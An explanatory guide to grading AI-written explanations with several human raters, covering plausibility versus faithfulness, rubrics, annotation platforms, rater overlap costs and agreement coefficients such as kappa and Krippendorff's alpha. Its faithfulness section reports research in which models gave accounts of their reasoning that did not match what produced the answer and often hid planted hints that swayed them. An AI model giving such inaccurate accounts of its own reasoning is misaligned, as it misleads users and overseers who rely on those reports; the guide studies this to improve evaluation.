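# Using several human raters to grade the explanations that AI models write

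## What raters are asked to judge

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, often justify their answers in prose, and developers and researchers pay people, called raters, to grade that prose. A free-text explanation is any passage in which a model gives reasons for its own output or describes how a model works. An item is one explanation plus any context the rater sees with it. The overlap is the number of raters who grade the same item independently.

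Suppose a model is asked "What is 36 + 59?" and answers 95, with this explanation: "I added the ones, 6 and 9, to get 15, and carried the 1. Then I added the tens, 3 and 5 plus the carried 1, to get 9, which makes 95." Three raters each grade the explanation from 1 to 5 without seeing the others' grades. The sum is right and the method is the one children learn at school, so the raters could easily all give it a 5. How useful those grades are depends on which property of the explanation the raters had in mind.

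### Kinds of explanation

The addition item shows the simplest kind of explanation, which gives reasons for an answer. Models also write this kind when they sort text into categories and explain, for example, why they labelled a film review "negative". *ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,500 explanations of answers to multiple-choice commonsense questions, each graded by five raters. GPT-3.5 wrote only 1,000 of them. People wrote another 2,000, and the remaining 500 were human texts that GPT-3.5 had made more fluent, so the grades describe explanations in general more than model output.

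A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, and it can run to many lines. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical response calculates the hypotenuse with Pythagoras's theorem (25 + 144 = 169, so 13 cm), then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Sometimes a model writes a wrong intermediate value, such as 16 for the hypotenuse, but then continues with 13 and reaches the correct answer. Raters have to check every step to catch this kind of error, because the final answer is right.

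Other explanations describe part of a model rather than a single answer. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks attach short descriptions, such as "lizards", to individual neurons, the small units whose activity rises for some inputs and not for others. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), three raters per neuron looked at the ten images that activated it most and marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed with the description. The raters were crowd workers, recruited from an open online marketplace without proof of professional training in the subject. Fluent wording doesn't show that a description is accurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older language model and found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

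### Properties a grade can target

| Property | What the rater decides | The 36 + 59 explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | Are its statements true? | As arithmetic, yes |
| Support | Which answer does it back? | 95, the answer the model gave |
| Completeness | Does it leave out anything necessary? | Depends on the standard |
| Clarity | Is it easy to follow? | Yes |
| Plausibility | Does it seem convincing and sensible? | Very |
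| Faithfulness | Does it report what produced the answer? | No |

The "no" in the bottom row is based on research at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, which traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it did this sum. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths, one estimating the total and the other working out the exact last digit, which combine to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it described carrying the 1. The explanation therefore scores close to full marks for plausibility but very low for faithfulness. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide.

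In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating plausibility from faithfulness because many researchers were conflating them. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and they hold that human grades measure only plausibility. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation persuasive, and assumes it gives the model's actual reasons.

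Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate, even if it doesn't account for every computation. One way to test this is to plant a hint. For example, a tester can add the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle question. If the model then changes its answer to 32 without mentioning the hint, the steps it wrote were not the real reason for its answer. In experiments of this type that Barez and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. They also note other researchers' caution that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Results can also depend on whether raters see the reasoning text or only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of 12 more models in which the two acknowledged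 hints at different rates.

An explanation can also do well on some of the remaining properties and badly on others. One item in ACORN asks why a woman awakened and offers two causes, that she took sleeping pills or that her husband was snoring. GPT-3.5's explanation calls the pills a direct cause of awakening and the snoring an indirect one. By majority vote, the raters marked it well written, relevant and clear about the difference between the options, but also false, and they gave it one star out of five overall. Brassard and colleagues also asked raters which answer each explanation supports, and they treat a mismatch with the model's own answer as a sign of unfaithfulness. This check would miss the addition item, where the explanation matches the answer.

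An explanation can also be faithful but wrong. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, imagine someone who works out 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 as 11 and explains that 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 and 1 + 10 is 11. The explanation accurately reports that person's reasoning, but the correct result is 5.5. A reader who has forgotten that multiplication comes before addition may well find the explanation convincing.

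Completeness is the hardest of the six to judge, because readers and researchers apply different standards. People usually name only one or two causes when they explain something. In Kunz and Kuhlmann's example, most listeners would accept methane from cattle as the reason eating less beef helps the climate, although land use and deforestation matter too. The addition explanation is complete by that everyday standard, but it fails the standard of Barez and colleagues, who want every critical cause of the model's output, because it omits the rough-estimate path.

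Plausibility varies with the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. Raters without specific training also tend to use their own criteria, so studies write a rubric, a set of criteria for each grade. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) built a rubric for explanations that separates language (grammar, word choice, cohesion) from content (such as coherence, conciseness and the plausibility of the evidence), because models sometimes produce text that is good only on the surface. They left out faithfulness because it concerns a model's internal workings and is too specific for a general rubric, so a high grade under their rubric is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

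### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far grades would stay the same if other raters of the same kind gave them, and validity is how far grades capture the property the study sets out to measure. Many projects check only reliability. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on the quality of human labeling and reports interviews with ten researchers who had done such work. It finds that teams rely on agreement between raters as their main sign of quality, often using an agreement coefficient, which is usually corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It also points out that raters can agree while all misreading the concept in the same way.

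The three fives for the addition item are reliable, and they are valid if the study is about plausibility. They are just as reliable but wrong if the study reports them as a measure of faithfulness.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that earlier studies of neuron descriptions showed raters only the images that activate a neuron most. Suppose a neuron responds to lizards and its description is "animals". Its top ten images all show animals, so three careful raters will agree that the description fits, even though most pictures of animals don't activate the neuron. Adding more raters wouldn't correct this mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues had raters mark whether the described thing appears in images drawn from the neuron's full range of activity, then calculated how closely the marks match that activity.

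The final grade can be reliable even when agreement between raters is low, because averaging several grades reduces random error. Suppose an explanation deserves a 4, and each rater's grade differs from that value by an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ points. The average of n grades then has a standard deviation of σ/√n. With σ = 1, two raters will often differ by a point or more, but the average of three grades has a standard deviation of about 0.58, and the average of nine about 0.33. The formula assumes that errors are independent. If all raters misread the explanation in the same way, adding more raters does not reduce the resulting error.

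### Why one rater is not enough

You can't tell from a single grade whether it is wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues had nine crowd workers label each of 300 images for clear concepts such as "lizard". They estimated that about 13% of the individual labels were wrong, even though this task was easier than judging prose. If errors at that rate are independent, a majority of three raters is wrong about 4.6% of the time and a majority of five about 1.8%.

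When serious flaws are rare, even a modest error rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If ten of 1,000 explanations contain a serious flaw, one rater with a 13% error rate would flag about nine of the ten, along with roughly 129 sound ones.

ACORN gives a rough idea of how using fewer raters affects the grades given to explanations. Majority grades from three randomly chosen raters had a correlation of 0.89 with those of the full panel of five, and grades from four raters had a correlation of 0.91. The smaller groups were drawn from the same panel, which inflates the correlations. Agreement with the panel also shows only that the grades are reliable, which doesn't make them correct.

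When several raters grade the same item, their grades must be reduced to a single grade, either by aggregation, which is a calculation such as an average or a majority vote, or by adjudication, in which another, usually more senior, person decides. The choice of method depends on why the raters disagreed, and three sources of disagreement need different remedies.

Suppose three raters grade the addition explanation for completeness and give it 5, 2 and 3. The 2 may be a **slip**, if the rater was tired and skipped the second sentence. It may come from **unclear instructions**, if the rubric doesn't say whether a complete explanation must justify carrying or only mention it. It may also reflect a **real difference of judgment**, if all three raters read carefully and understood the rubric the same way, but the one who gave the 2 teaches arithmetic and thinks an explanation without place value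 explains very little. Averaging reduces the effect of slips and better instructions reduce misunderstandings, but neither will change the teacher's considered view, and a study that counts that view as an error loses information.

Harvey and colleagues call these sources error, ambiguity and subjectivity, and add two more that are better seen as faults in the set-up. "Impossibility" means that the item lacks information a rater needs, as when raters have to grade faithfulness from the text alone. "Identity" means that the wrong sort of rater did the work. For example, an LLM judge, a language model that grades text in place of human raters or beside them, is the wrong sort if the aim was to learn what people prefer.

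The share of each source of disagreement varies widely, and the available counts come from tasks other than grading explanations. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) sorted disagreements over labels for names of people, places and organizations, and attributed 10.5% of them in English, 41.5% in Danish and 67.2% in Bavarian to annotator error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two collections of human preferences between AI answers, in which pure error explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. Sorting disagreements also requires judgment. The two people who classified a sample of the English disagreements in the 2024 study reached only moderate agreement, and had most trouble telling an annotator's error from an ambiguous text.

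Studies can be designed to make the sorting easier. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labeled the logical relation between two sentences and explained each label. Later they judged their own and each other's explanations, and a label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still supported it. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency* (2026) tried to separate unclear instructions from differences in judgment by running about 50 pilot samples and fixing the guidelines before collecting five labels per sample. All five labels differed in about 1% of cases, which the team takes as a sign that the instructions had become clear. This is weak evidence, because even five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

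### Three meanings of "qualified"

Studies often describe their raters as qualified, a word with three different meanings, one of which is having a professional credential. A domain expert is a rater with professional training in the subject of the explanation, such as a physician or a lawyer. Credentials also matter for writing explanations. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues hired three professionals with experience in language assessment, along with four general contractors, to write explanations to compare with those of models.

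On crowdsourcing platforms, a qualification is usually a screening test. For ACORN, workers could apply if they had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99% or more. They didn't have to show a degree or license in any subject. Applicants graded six explanations, and the researchers compared their grades with those they had marked as acceptable in advance. Of the 700 people who took the test, 201 matched on at least 59% of the grades and moved on. The researchers eventually picked 28 by hand.

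**Training for the task** comes after selection, often as a calibration session in which raters practice grading and then discuss the results before the real grading starts. The 201 workers who passed ACORN's test went through trial rounds, during which the researchers answered questions and revised confusing passages in the guidelines.

Harvey and colleagues list the choice of rater population, the use of screening tests and the method of training as separate decisions, and a study can have one without the others. A physician who grades medical explanations without first seeing the rubric has a credential but no training. ACORN's 28 raters didn't need a credential, but they had passed a test and practiced. Comparing two such groups can't show which of the three factors made the difference, because the groups differ in all of them.

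## How platforms pass one explanation to several raters

Suppose a research team has 1,000 explanations to grade, including the explanation of 36 + 59. The team will probably use annotation software, whose settings determine which raters see each explanation and which grades end up in the results. Developers built this software for many kinds of data, including photographs and audio, and some of its features work badly for prose.

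### Drafting the rubric

The project starts with the rubric and its instructions, and published examples are often poor. Ruan, Wang and Wan (2024), in *Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines*, collected 227 sets of instructions for grading machine-written text, such as summaries and captions, from papers at three language-technology conferences and found at least one flaw in 77% of them. The most common flaws were ambiguous definitions and rating scales that don't explain what each point means. An instruction to "rate the completeness of the explanation from 1 to 5" has both flaws. The 77% figure covers only papers that published their instructions, about 30% of those that relied on human grading.

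Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, turn the eight types of flaw from that study into a checklist. Their report describes how Thomson Reuters, a legal and news information company, built a language model, and an appendix gives a template for any project in which experts produce reference grades. The template "hardens" the guideline in three steps before an expert sees it:

1. A language model drafts the guideline from a definition of the task, the list of possible grades and the difficult cases the team already knows about.
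2. A person revises the draft against the checklist: ethical oversights, unconscious bias, ambiguous definitions, unclear scales, missing edge cases, assumed background knowledge, inflexible instructions, and anything else.
3. A language model reads the revised draft, reasoning step by step from a few worked examples, and flags any flaws that remain.

This is meant to save expert time, since an expert given a vague instruction will spend part of the first session arguing about it. Chen and colleagues say the workflow has been effective in practice, but they don't compare hardened guidelines with ordinary ones. There is some evidence that the human step matters. When Ruan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 239 guidelines, more than half contained flaws, although GPT-3.5 is now a very old model.

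Language models can also serve as test readers. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between models to find category definitions for conversation turns that are probably ambiguous. An expert then answers questions about only those definitions. The model that rewrites them is instructed to take every rule from the expert's answers and to leave open whatever the expert left open. For the addition item, a check like this might catch the unclear instruction about carrying before anyone starts grading.

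### Choosing a question format

The team also has to decide whether raters will choose the better of two explanations, rate one explanation on a scale, or answer a list of specific questions.

Choosing between two explanations is simple for the rater, but the result depends on what each explanation is compared with. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to compare explanations by GPT-3, a model from 2020, with ones that people had written for existing datasets. The workers often preferred GPT-3's, but Wiegreffe and colleagues note that one of the datasets, CoS-E, contains many ungrammatical explanations. Workers strongly preferred the human explanations from two better datasets, with GPT-3 competitive in 47.3% of cases for ECQA and 36.4% for e-SNLI.

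In ratings that Brassard and colleagues later collected for ACORN, explanations from CoS-E averaged 1.89 stars out of five and those from ECQA averaged 3.05, so an explanation can be better than a typical CoS-E one and still be bad. Wiegreffe and colleagues also asked people whether each GPT-3 explanation was acceptable on its own, and used the yes-or-no answers to train a filter that picks out acceptable ones. They found that GPT-3's explanations were often factual and grammatical but could do better at adding new information and supporting the answer.

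A rating on a scale measures how good an explanation is, provided that raters understand the scale in the same way, but explanations with similar ratings can still differ greatly. In ACORN, GPT-3.5's explanations of answers to one set of commonsense questions averaged 3.20 stars, slightly more than ECQA's explanations for the same set. But raters found that about 96% of the ECQA explanations made the difference between the possible answers clear, compared with about 1% of GPT-3.5's.

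Specific questions reveal such differences. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues built their rubric, Rubrik, entirely from yes/no decisions. The rater first checks whether the explanation names a choice and gives a reason, which makes it a "commentary". The rater then checks six qualities of language and content, such as grammar and conciseness. An explanation that passes all six and also offers evidence is a "justification", and the rater decides whether the evidence is plausible. An "argument" also tries to persuade, and it must make its stance clear.

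The rater stops as soon as an explanation fails. In one example, a question about logical fallacies, someone urges a boy to eat sheep's brains by mentioning starving children. The explanation correctly identifies an appeal to emotion, but it counts as a bad commentary because it repeats details from the question. Under this rule, a wordy explanation with excellent evidence ranks below a concise one with implausible evidence. That may suit a study of writing quality, but it would be strange for a team that cares mostly about whether explanations are right.

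Rubrik's dataset, CUBE, contains 26,420 explanations, but two human experts graded only 920 of them. GPT-4o graded the same 920 and another 4,140, and the remaining 21,360 have no grade. Among those 920, bad commentaries written by models usually lacked conciseness, while bad ones written by people more often lacked coherence.

Raters can disagree even on yes/no questions. ACORN measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Its raters reached 0.61 on the overall star rating but only 0.37 on the yes/no question of whether an explanation was well written. Their agreement was highest, at 0.87, on which answer the explanation supports. "Well written" covered coherence, grammar and fluency, so two raters could say no for different reasons, or disagree about how many small mistakes are too many.

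### Screening and calibrating raters

Brassard and colleagues screened ACORN's applicants with a test of six explanations. Platforms can automate this kind of test. HumanSignal's Label Studio can keep new raters out of a project until their grades match the team's own answers often enough, and can pause those who later fall short. According to HumanSignal's *Review annotations in Label Studio*, each item can have only one "ground truth" answer. This works for deciding whether a photograph shows a stop sign. But if the team gave the addition explanation a 3 for completeness, exact matching would mark a thoughtful rater wrong for giving it a 4. Brassard and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for overall alignment instead of exact matches.

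Pausing raters has a similar drawback. When Label Studio pauses raters for weak results, they can still revise the grades that reviewers rejected, and they return to normal work once reviewers accept enough of the revisions. This is useful practice when labels are objective, but when grades are opinions, it teaches raters to guess what the reviewer thinks.

Experts also need screening. Chen and colleagues recommend matching raters to the narrow specialty of the text, because a good cardiologist may not be able to grade an explanation of an oncology scan. They advise planning for this before setting the study's size, since very few people may be suitable.

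The calibration session comes next. In the Thomson template, the practice items are deliberately varied and include many awkward cases. The experts grade them alone, then discuss their differences, and the team updates the guideline. They grade alone first so that the discussion shows how each of them read the rubric before hearing other opinions. If two people can't settle a point, a neutral expert the team chose beforehand decides. Chen and colleagues say that skipping this session is the most common cause of low agreement, but they give no figures.

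Suppose the three raters give the addition explanation 5, 2 and 3 for completeness in this session. They discuss the scores and find that they disagree about carrying, so the team adds a sentence to the rubric: "A complete explanation must include the reason the 1 moves to the tens column." The first rater then lowers the 5. The raters now know how to apply the rubric, although someone could still object that the new sentence sets the wrong standard.

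### Assignment and independent grading

The team sets the overlap, which is the number of raters who grade each item. In Label Studio, a project can automatically distribute items to whoever is free, with a minimum number of raters per item, or a manager can assign them by hand. HumanSignal, the company behind Label Studio, suggests automatic distribution when any two people will do and manual assignment when an item has to go to two particular people. A study that needs one physician and one layperson for every explanation would use manual assignment.

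*Heterogeneous Annotator Coverage* describes finer controls in Potato, a tool that researchers set up with configuration files. A project can give each item one rater by default and send a random sample to three, taking the same proportion from each subject area. It can also set quotas by role, such as 30 items for each expert and 200 for each novice. These quotas limit each person's workload but don't ensure that an expert sees every item. If a project has 1,000 explanations and two experts who rate 30 each, at least 940 explanations would be rated only by novices.

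A platform's settings don't always do what their names suggest. Older versions of Potato ignored one setting for the number of raters per item, so studies set to three raters had no limit. Counting the grades per item in the finished data is a quick way to catch this kind of fault.

Raters should grade without seeing each other's answers. Encord, a commercial platform, hides other people's labels by default. Its "Show peer annotations" option makes the other raters wait until the first rater has finished, then shows them that rater's labels. Encord offers this to make labels more consistent, but it would make an agreement score almost meaningless, because a second rater who gives a 5 after seeing a 5 may have gone along with the first.

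Label Studio can also hide raters' names from the people who review their work, so that reviewers don't trust a grade because of who gave it. Label Studio's *3 Annotation Team Playbooks to Boost Label Quality and Speed* recommends giving busy experts "prelabels", draft answers from a model that the experts correct. This saves time on medical images. When experts grade explanations, though, a draft grade could sway all three in the same direction, so their agreement would partly reflect the model's opinion.

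### What the agreement score measures

When enough raters have finished, the software calculates how much they agree. The paid edition of Label Studio compares every pair of raters and averages the results, as HumanSignal's *Task agreement and how it is calculated* explains. Its built-in metric for ratings gives a pair 1 if the ratings are identical and 0 otherwise. Grades of 5, 5 and 4 score 33%, because one of the three pairs matches. Grades of 5, 5 and 1 get the same score, even though the raters disagree much more. A team can write its own metric that gives partial credit for close ratings, and probably should do so for star ratings.

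When the grades have an order, Potato's agreement measures take into account how far apart they are. Potato also reports agreement on each question separately, so a team can see, for example, that its raters agree about factual correctness but not about clarity. But if the team doesn't list the labels of a word scale, Potato sorts them alphabetically, so "Low, Medium, High" becomes "High, Low, Medium" and the gap between Medium and High counts as two steps instead of one.

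Before version 2.8.3, Potato also miscalculated agreement for several answer formats, including the choice between two options. It compared the name of the field that stored each answer instead of the answer itself, and that name was the same for every rater. As a result, one study that sorted items into a taxonomy got a perfect agreement score regardless of what its raters had chosen. Potato's developers advise recalculating the affected scores. This is a good reason to work out the agreement for a few items by hand, especially if the result looks too good.

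Automatic scores suit categories and image regions best. If two raters draw boxes around the same car, the software can divide the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, which gives a useful measure of how closely the raters agree. These tools have no comparable measure for written comments. Label Studio compares comments by edit distance, which is based on the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. By that measure, "The carry is unexplained" is nearly identical to "The carry is explained" but very different from "It never says why you carry the 1", which makes the same criticism.

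Potato leaves free text out of its agreement report, on the grounds that "Absent is honest; a number would not be." A practical solution is to collect the grade in a structured field and use the comment as background for whoever reviews the item. The agreement score then covers only the grade, so if two raters both give the addition explanation a 3, one because it doesn't mention place value and the other because it is too long, the software will report perfect agreement.

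### Items on which raters disagree

An item with a low agreement score can go to more raters or to a reviewer. In Label Studio, the team sets a threshold and a maximum number of additional raters, and the platform sends items that score below the threshold to more raters. The maximum matters because some disagreements are real differences of judgment, which more grades won't remove. If a team keeps adding raters until the score passes the threshold, it will sometimes stop when the raters agree only by chance.

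Label Studio recommends a "2+1" approach for large outsourced workforces in fields such as content moderation. Outside raters grade each item, and a small in-house team handles the disagreements. This depends on the in-house team being better judges than the raters, which is easier to establish for a company's own moderation rules than for the quality of an explanation.

A reviewer in Label Studio can accept a grade, correct it and accept it, or reject it. After a rejection, the item may go back to the original rater or to a new one. If it goes back, the original rater knows that a reviewer objected, so the revised grade is no longer an independent opinion. Sending the item to a new rater avoids this but requires another grading.

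Potato can add a third rater after two disagree, or send low-agreement items from its overlap sample straight to an adjudicator. Encord sends every item to a reviewer after grading. In projects that use "Determine consensus", the reviewer decides whether enough raters agree and picks one rater's labels as the best. In projects that use "Review and refine", the reviewer can combine labels from several raters and edit them. Combining works well for boxes on an image, where one rater found the car and another found the cyclist, but merging two written criticisms produces a comment that neither rater made.

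By default, Encord lets someone with both the rater and reviewer roles review an item they graded themselves. It also sends items without consensus to an archive. A team that analyzes only the completed items therefore loses the explanations that divided people most, and the remaining set will look easier to grade than the full set.

### The final record

The platforms also differ in which grade they treat as the result. Labelbox uses the first set of labels entered for an item unless a reviewer selects another. If nobody reviews the addition explanation, its grade comes from whoever submitted first, even if the other two raters agreed on a different one. Encord's standard export for consensus projects includes only the labels that a reviewer marked as best.

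Keeping only one grade is convenient for training a model that needs one label per image, but in research on explanations the discarded grades are often the most informative part. With grades of 5, 2 and 3 and the raters' comments, someone can later work out whether the 2 was a slip, a misreading or a considered view. If only the 3 is kept, they can't tell that the raters disagreed. A useful record therefore includes every original grade with an anonymous code for the rater, the version of the rubric in force, and any change made after discussion or review.

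### Two complete protocols

**ACORN** used crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The guidelines defined each question, showed three examples and answered questions that workers had asked. Each of the 3,500 explanations went to five of the 28 chosen workers, who said which answer it supported and gave it one to five stars. They also judged whether it was well written, relevant and factual, how much new information it added, whether it contained anything unnecessary, and whether it contrasted the possible answers.

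The main round produced 17,500 gradings and 140,000 answers. Brassard and colleagues paid $0.25 per task, which they estimated at about $20 an hour. If a task was one explanation, the main round cost roughly $4,400 before fees, and workers spent about 45 seconds answering eight questions on each explanation. That is enough time to read two sentences about why a man went camping, but far too little to check a long chain of thought.

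The organizers combined the five grades by majority vote and broke ties in favor of the better label. On a five-star scale, this turns grades of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 into a 5, although their average is 3. The team also used a statistical model to predict the overall star rating from the workers' other answers. New information accounted for 58% of the predictive importance and factual correctness for 20%, so workers seem to have given high ratings mainly to explanations that told them something new. Researchers also used the dataset to test language models as raters.

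In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), professionals chose between explanations. GPT-4o acted as an LLM judge, scoring chatbots' replies to people in psychological crisis and explaining its scores with reasons such as that a reply offered advice but asked no open-ended questions about the person's distress. Each of three prompting methods produced one explanation per reply for 400 replies, and comparing the methods two at a time gave 1,200 pairs.

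Three raters with backgrounds in psychology and AI alignment judged all 1,200 pairs independently. They had already worked together on scoring the replies, after practicing on 100 examples. For each pair, they saw the user's message, the chatbot's reply and two explanations labelled A and B. They chose the better explanation based on sound reasoning, references to specific parts of the reply, and consistency with the score. They had to pick one even when the two were close, and the majority choice won. The researchers' method was preferred in 65% of its decided comparisons with one alternative and 82% with the other.

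Some features of the design make these results hard to interpret. Raters were instructed to ignore whether the score was correct, so a persuasive defense of a wrong score could win. This could well have happened, since the LLM judge tended to score replies more generously than experts did. The methods also produced different forms of explanation, and raters could probably tell a general impression from a point-by-point assessment. Cai and colleagues describe the agreement as acceptable but give no figure for it. They also count 54 pairs as wins for neither side, although a majority vote of three forced choices always produces a winner.

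ACORN's grades can show that crowd workers find an explanation poor in absolute terms, and why. The Chinese study can show which of three methods professionals prefer, but a clinician might still reject the explanations from all three.

### The cost of a third rater

The team with 1,000 explanations can now compare designs. In the second row's design, a third rater sees only the 20% of explanations on which the first two raters disagreed.

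| Design | Gradings |
|---|---|
| Three raters for every item | 3,000 |
| Two raters, plus a third for the 20% that split | 2,000 + 200 = 2,200 |
| One rater, with three for a 10% sample | 900 + 300 = 1,200 |

The last design is close to what Potato recommends for most language projects. It shows how well raters agree in general, but 900 of the explanations receive only one grade, which nobody checks.

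The second design saves 800 gradings, or 27%. For a single yes/no question, its final grades are just as accurate, provided the third rater is of the same kind as the others, because a third rater can't change the majority once two have agreed. If raters make independent errors at the same rate on every item, and two raters disagree on 20% of items, then each rater is wrong about 11% of the time, and both designs leave about 35 wrong grades in 1,000.

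With the cheaper design, the team loses disagreements that could alert it to errors. With three raters on every item, the third would disagree with an agreeing pair on about 100 explanations and would be right on about 11 of them. A reviewer who looked at all 100 could correct those 11. In the cheaper design, all 100 look unanimous, even where the third rater would have held a reasonable minority view, so the design is a poor choice for studying differences of judgment.

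Ratings on a scale would also lose some precision, because most explanations would get the average of two grades instead of three. If each grade has a random error of one point, the error of the average would be about 0.71 points instead of 0.58.

The extra grades can also distort the agreement score. Suppose pairs agree on 80% of items before a third rater grades the disputed ones. On a yes/no question, the third rater must side with one of the first two, which raises each disputed item's score from 0 to 33%. The project's average then rises from 80% to about 87%, although no rater has changed a grade. The team can avoid this by calculating agreement from the first two grades only.

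Avoiding 800 gradings saves $200 at ACORN's rate, or about $6,700 if the raters are experts who are paid $100 an hour and need five minutes per explanation. But if the third rater is a senior specialist who costs five times as much per grading as each of the first two, the 200 extra gradings cost as much as 1,000 ordinary ones, which cancels the saving.

The 20% disagreement rate also applies to only one question. A rubric with eight questions gives two raters eight chances to disagree, and Potato adds a rater if disagreement on any question crosses the threshold. If raters disagreed on 20% of the items for each question, independently of the other questions, 83% of the explanations would need a third rater, and the total would be about 2,830 gradings. The actual figure would be lower because answers about the same explanation tend to be correlated. A team can also keep most of the saving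 by asking the third rater only the disputed questions.

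## Measuring agreement between raters

Two raters who give the same grade to 90% of explanations may be applying the rubric carefully, or they may be passing nearly everything without much thought. Statisticians devised agreement coefficients to tell these cases apart. Each depends on an assumption about how often raters would agree by chance and a choice about how serious each kind of disagreement is, so different coefficients can have very different values for the same grades.

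### Percent agreement

For two raters, percent agreement is the share of items they grade identically. With three or more, it is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items.

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that percent agreement is a poor basis for comparing studies because it depends on the number of possible grades. Two people who choose at random will agree half the time with two grades, a third of the time with three, and a fifth of the time on a five-star scale. A team that converts its star ratings to pass or fail will therefore see agreement rise, even though its raters are no better.

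Percent agreement also depends on how common each grade is. If two raters each pass 95% of items at random, they will agree on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. Percent agreement is still worth reporting because it is easy to understand and several of the other measures are calculated from it.

### Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

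κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

Jacob Cohen published kappa in 1960 for two raters who choose among unordered categories. His version of chance keeps each rater's habits but removes any link to the items. If the first rater gives grade k to a share aₖ of the items and the second gives it to a share bₖ, then:

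Pₑ = Σₖ aₖbₖ

In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

Joseph Fleiss published a version for more than two raters in 1971. If r raters grade each item, nᵢₖ of them give item i the grade k, and pₖ is the share of all grades in the study that are k, then:

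Pₒ = the average over items of Σₖ nᵢₖ(nᵢₖ − 1) / (r(r − 1))

Pₑ = Σₖ pₖ²

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of grades for each item, but different people can grade different items, which suits platforms that distribute items to whoever is free. Despite its name, it extends an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which estimates chance agreement from all the raters' grades combined rather than from each rater's grades separately. Pooling the grades lowers the result for the 100 utterances only slightly, from 0.35 to 0.34.

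Artstein and Poesio recommend pooling when the aim is to measure reliability, because the result should hold for other raters from the same population, not just the two who did the work. They see a different use for Cohen's version, in judging how convincing an agreement is. For example, when an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst both say "buy", their advice is more convincing than the same advice from two analysts who think alike. The choice matters less as the number of raters grows. In one of their studies, with 18 participants, the two approaches never differed beyond the third decimal place.

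Both kappas treat a disagreement between grades of 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5. In 1968, Cohen added a weighted version for two raters that gives partial credit when their grades are close. For three or more raters, the usual solution is Krippendorff's alpha.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha compares disagreement within items with disagreement across the whole set of grades:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

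Dₒ is the average distance between two grades of the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between any two grades in the study. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a choice of distances to match the type of grade:

- **Nominal**, for unordered categories: 0 if the two grades match and 1 if they don't.
- **Ordinal**, for ranks: the distance depends on how many grades in the data lie between the two ranks.
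- **Interval**, for numbers with equal steps: the squared difference, so that 1 and 5 are sixteen times as far apart as 4 and 5.

Suppose three raters grade five explanations from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Grades | Average squared difference between raters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 0.667 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| C | 5, 4, 4 | 0.667 |
| D | 1, 3, 2 | 2 |
| E | 4, 4, 4 | 0 |

Dₒ is the average of the last column, 0.667. Dₑ is the average squared difference across all 105 possible pairs of the fifteen grades, 3.048. Interval alpha is therefore 1 − 0.667 / 3.048, or 0.78, even though the raters were unanimous on only two of the five explanations. Most of their disagreements were a single point, while the explanations ranged from poor to very good.

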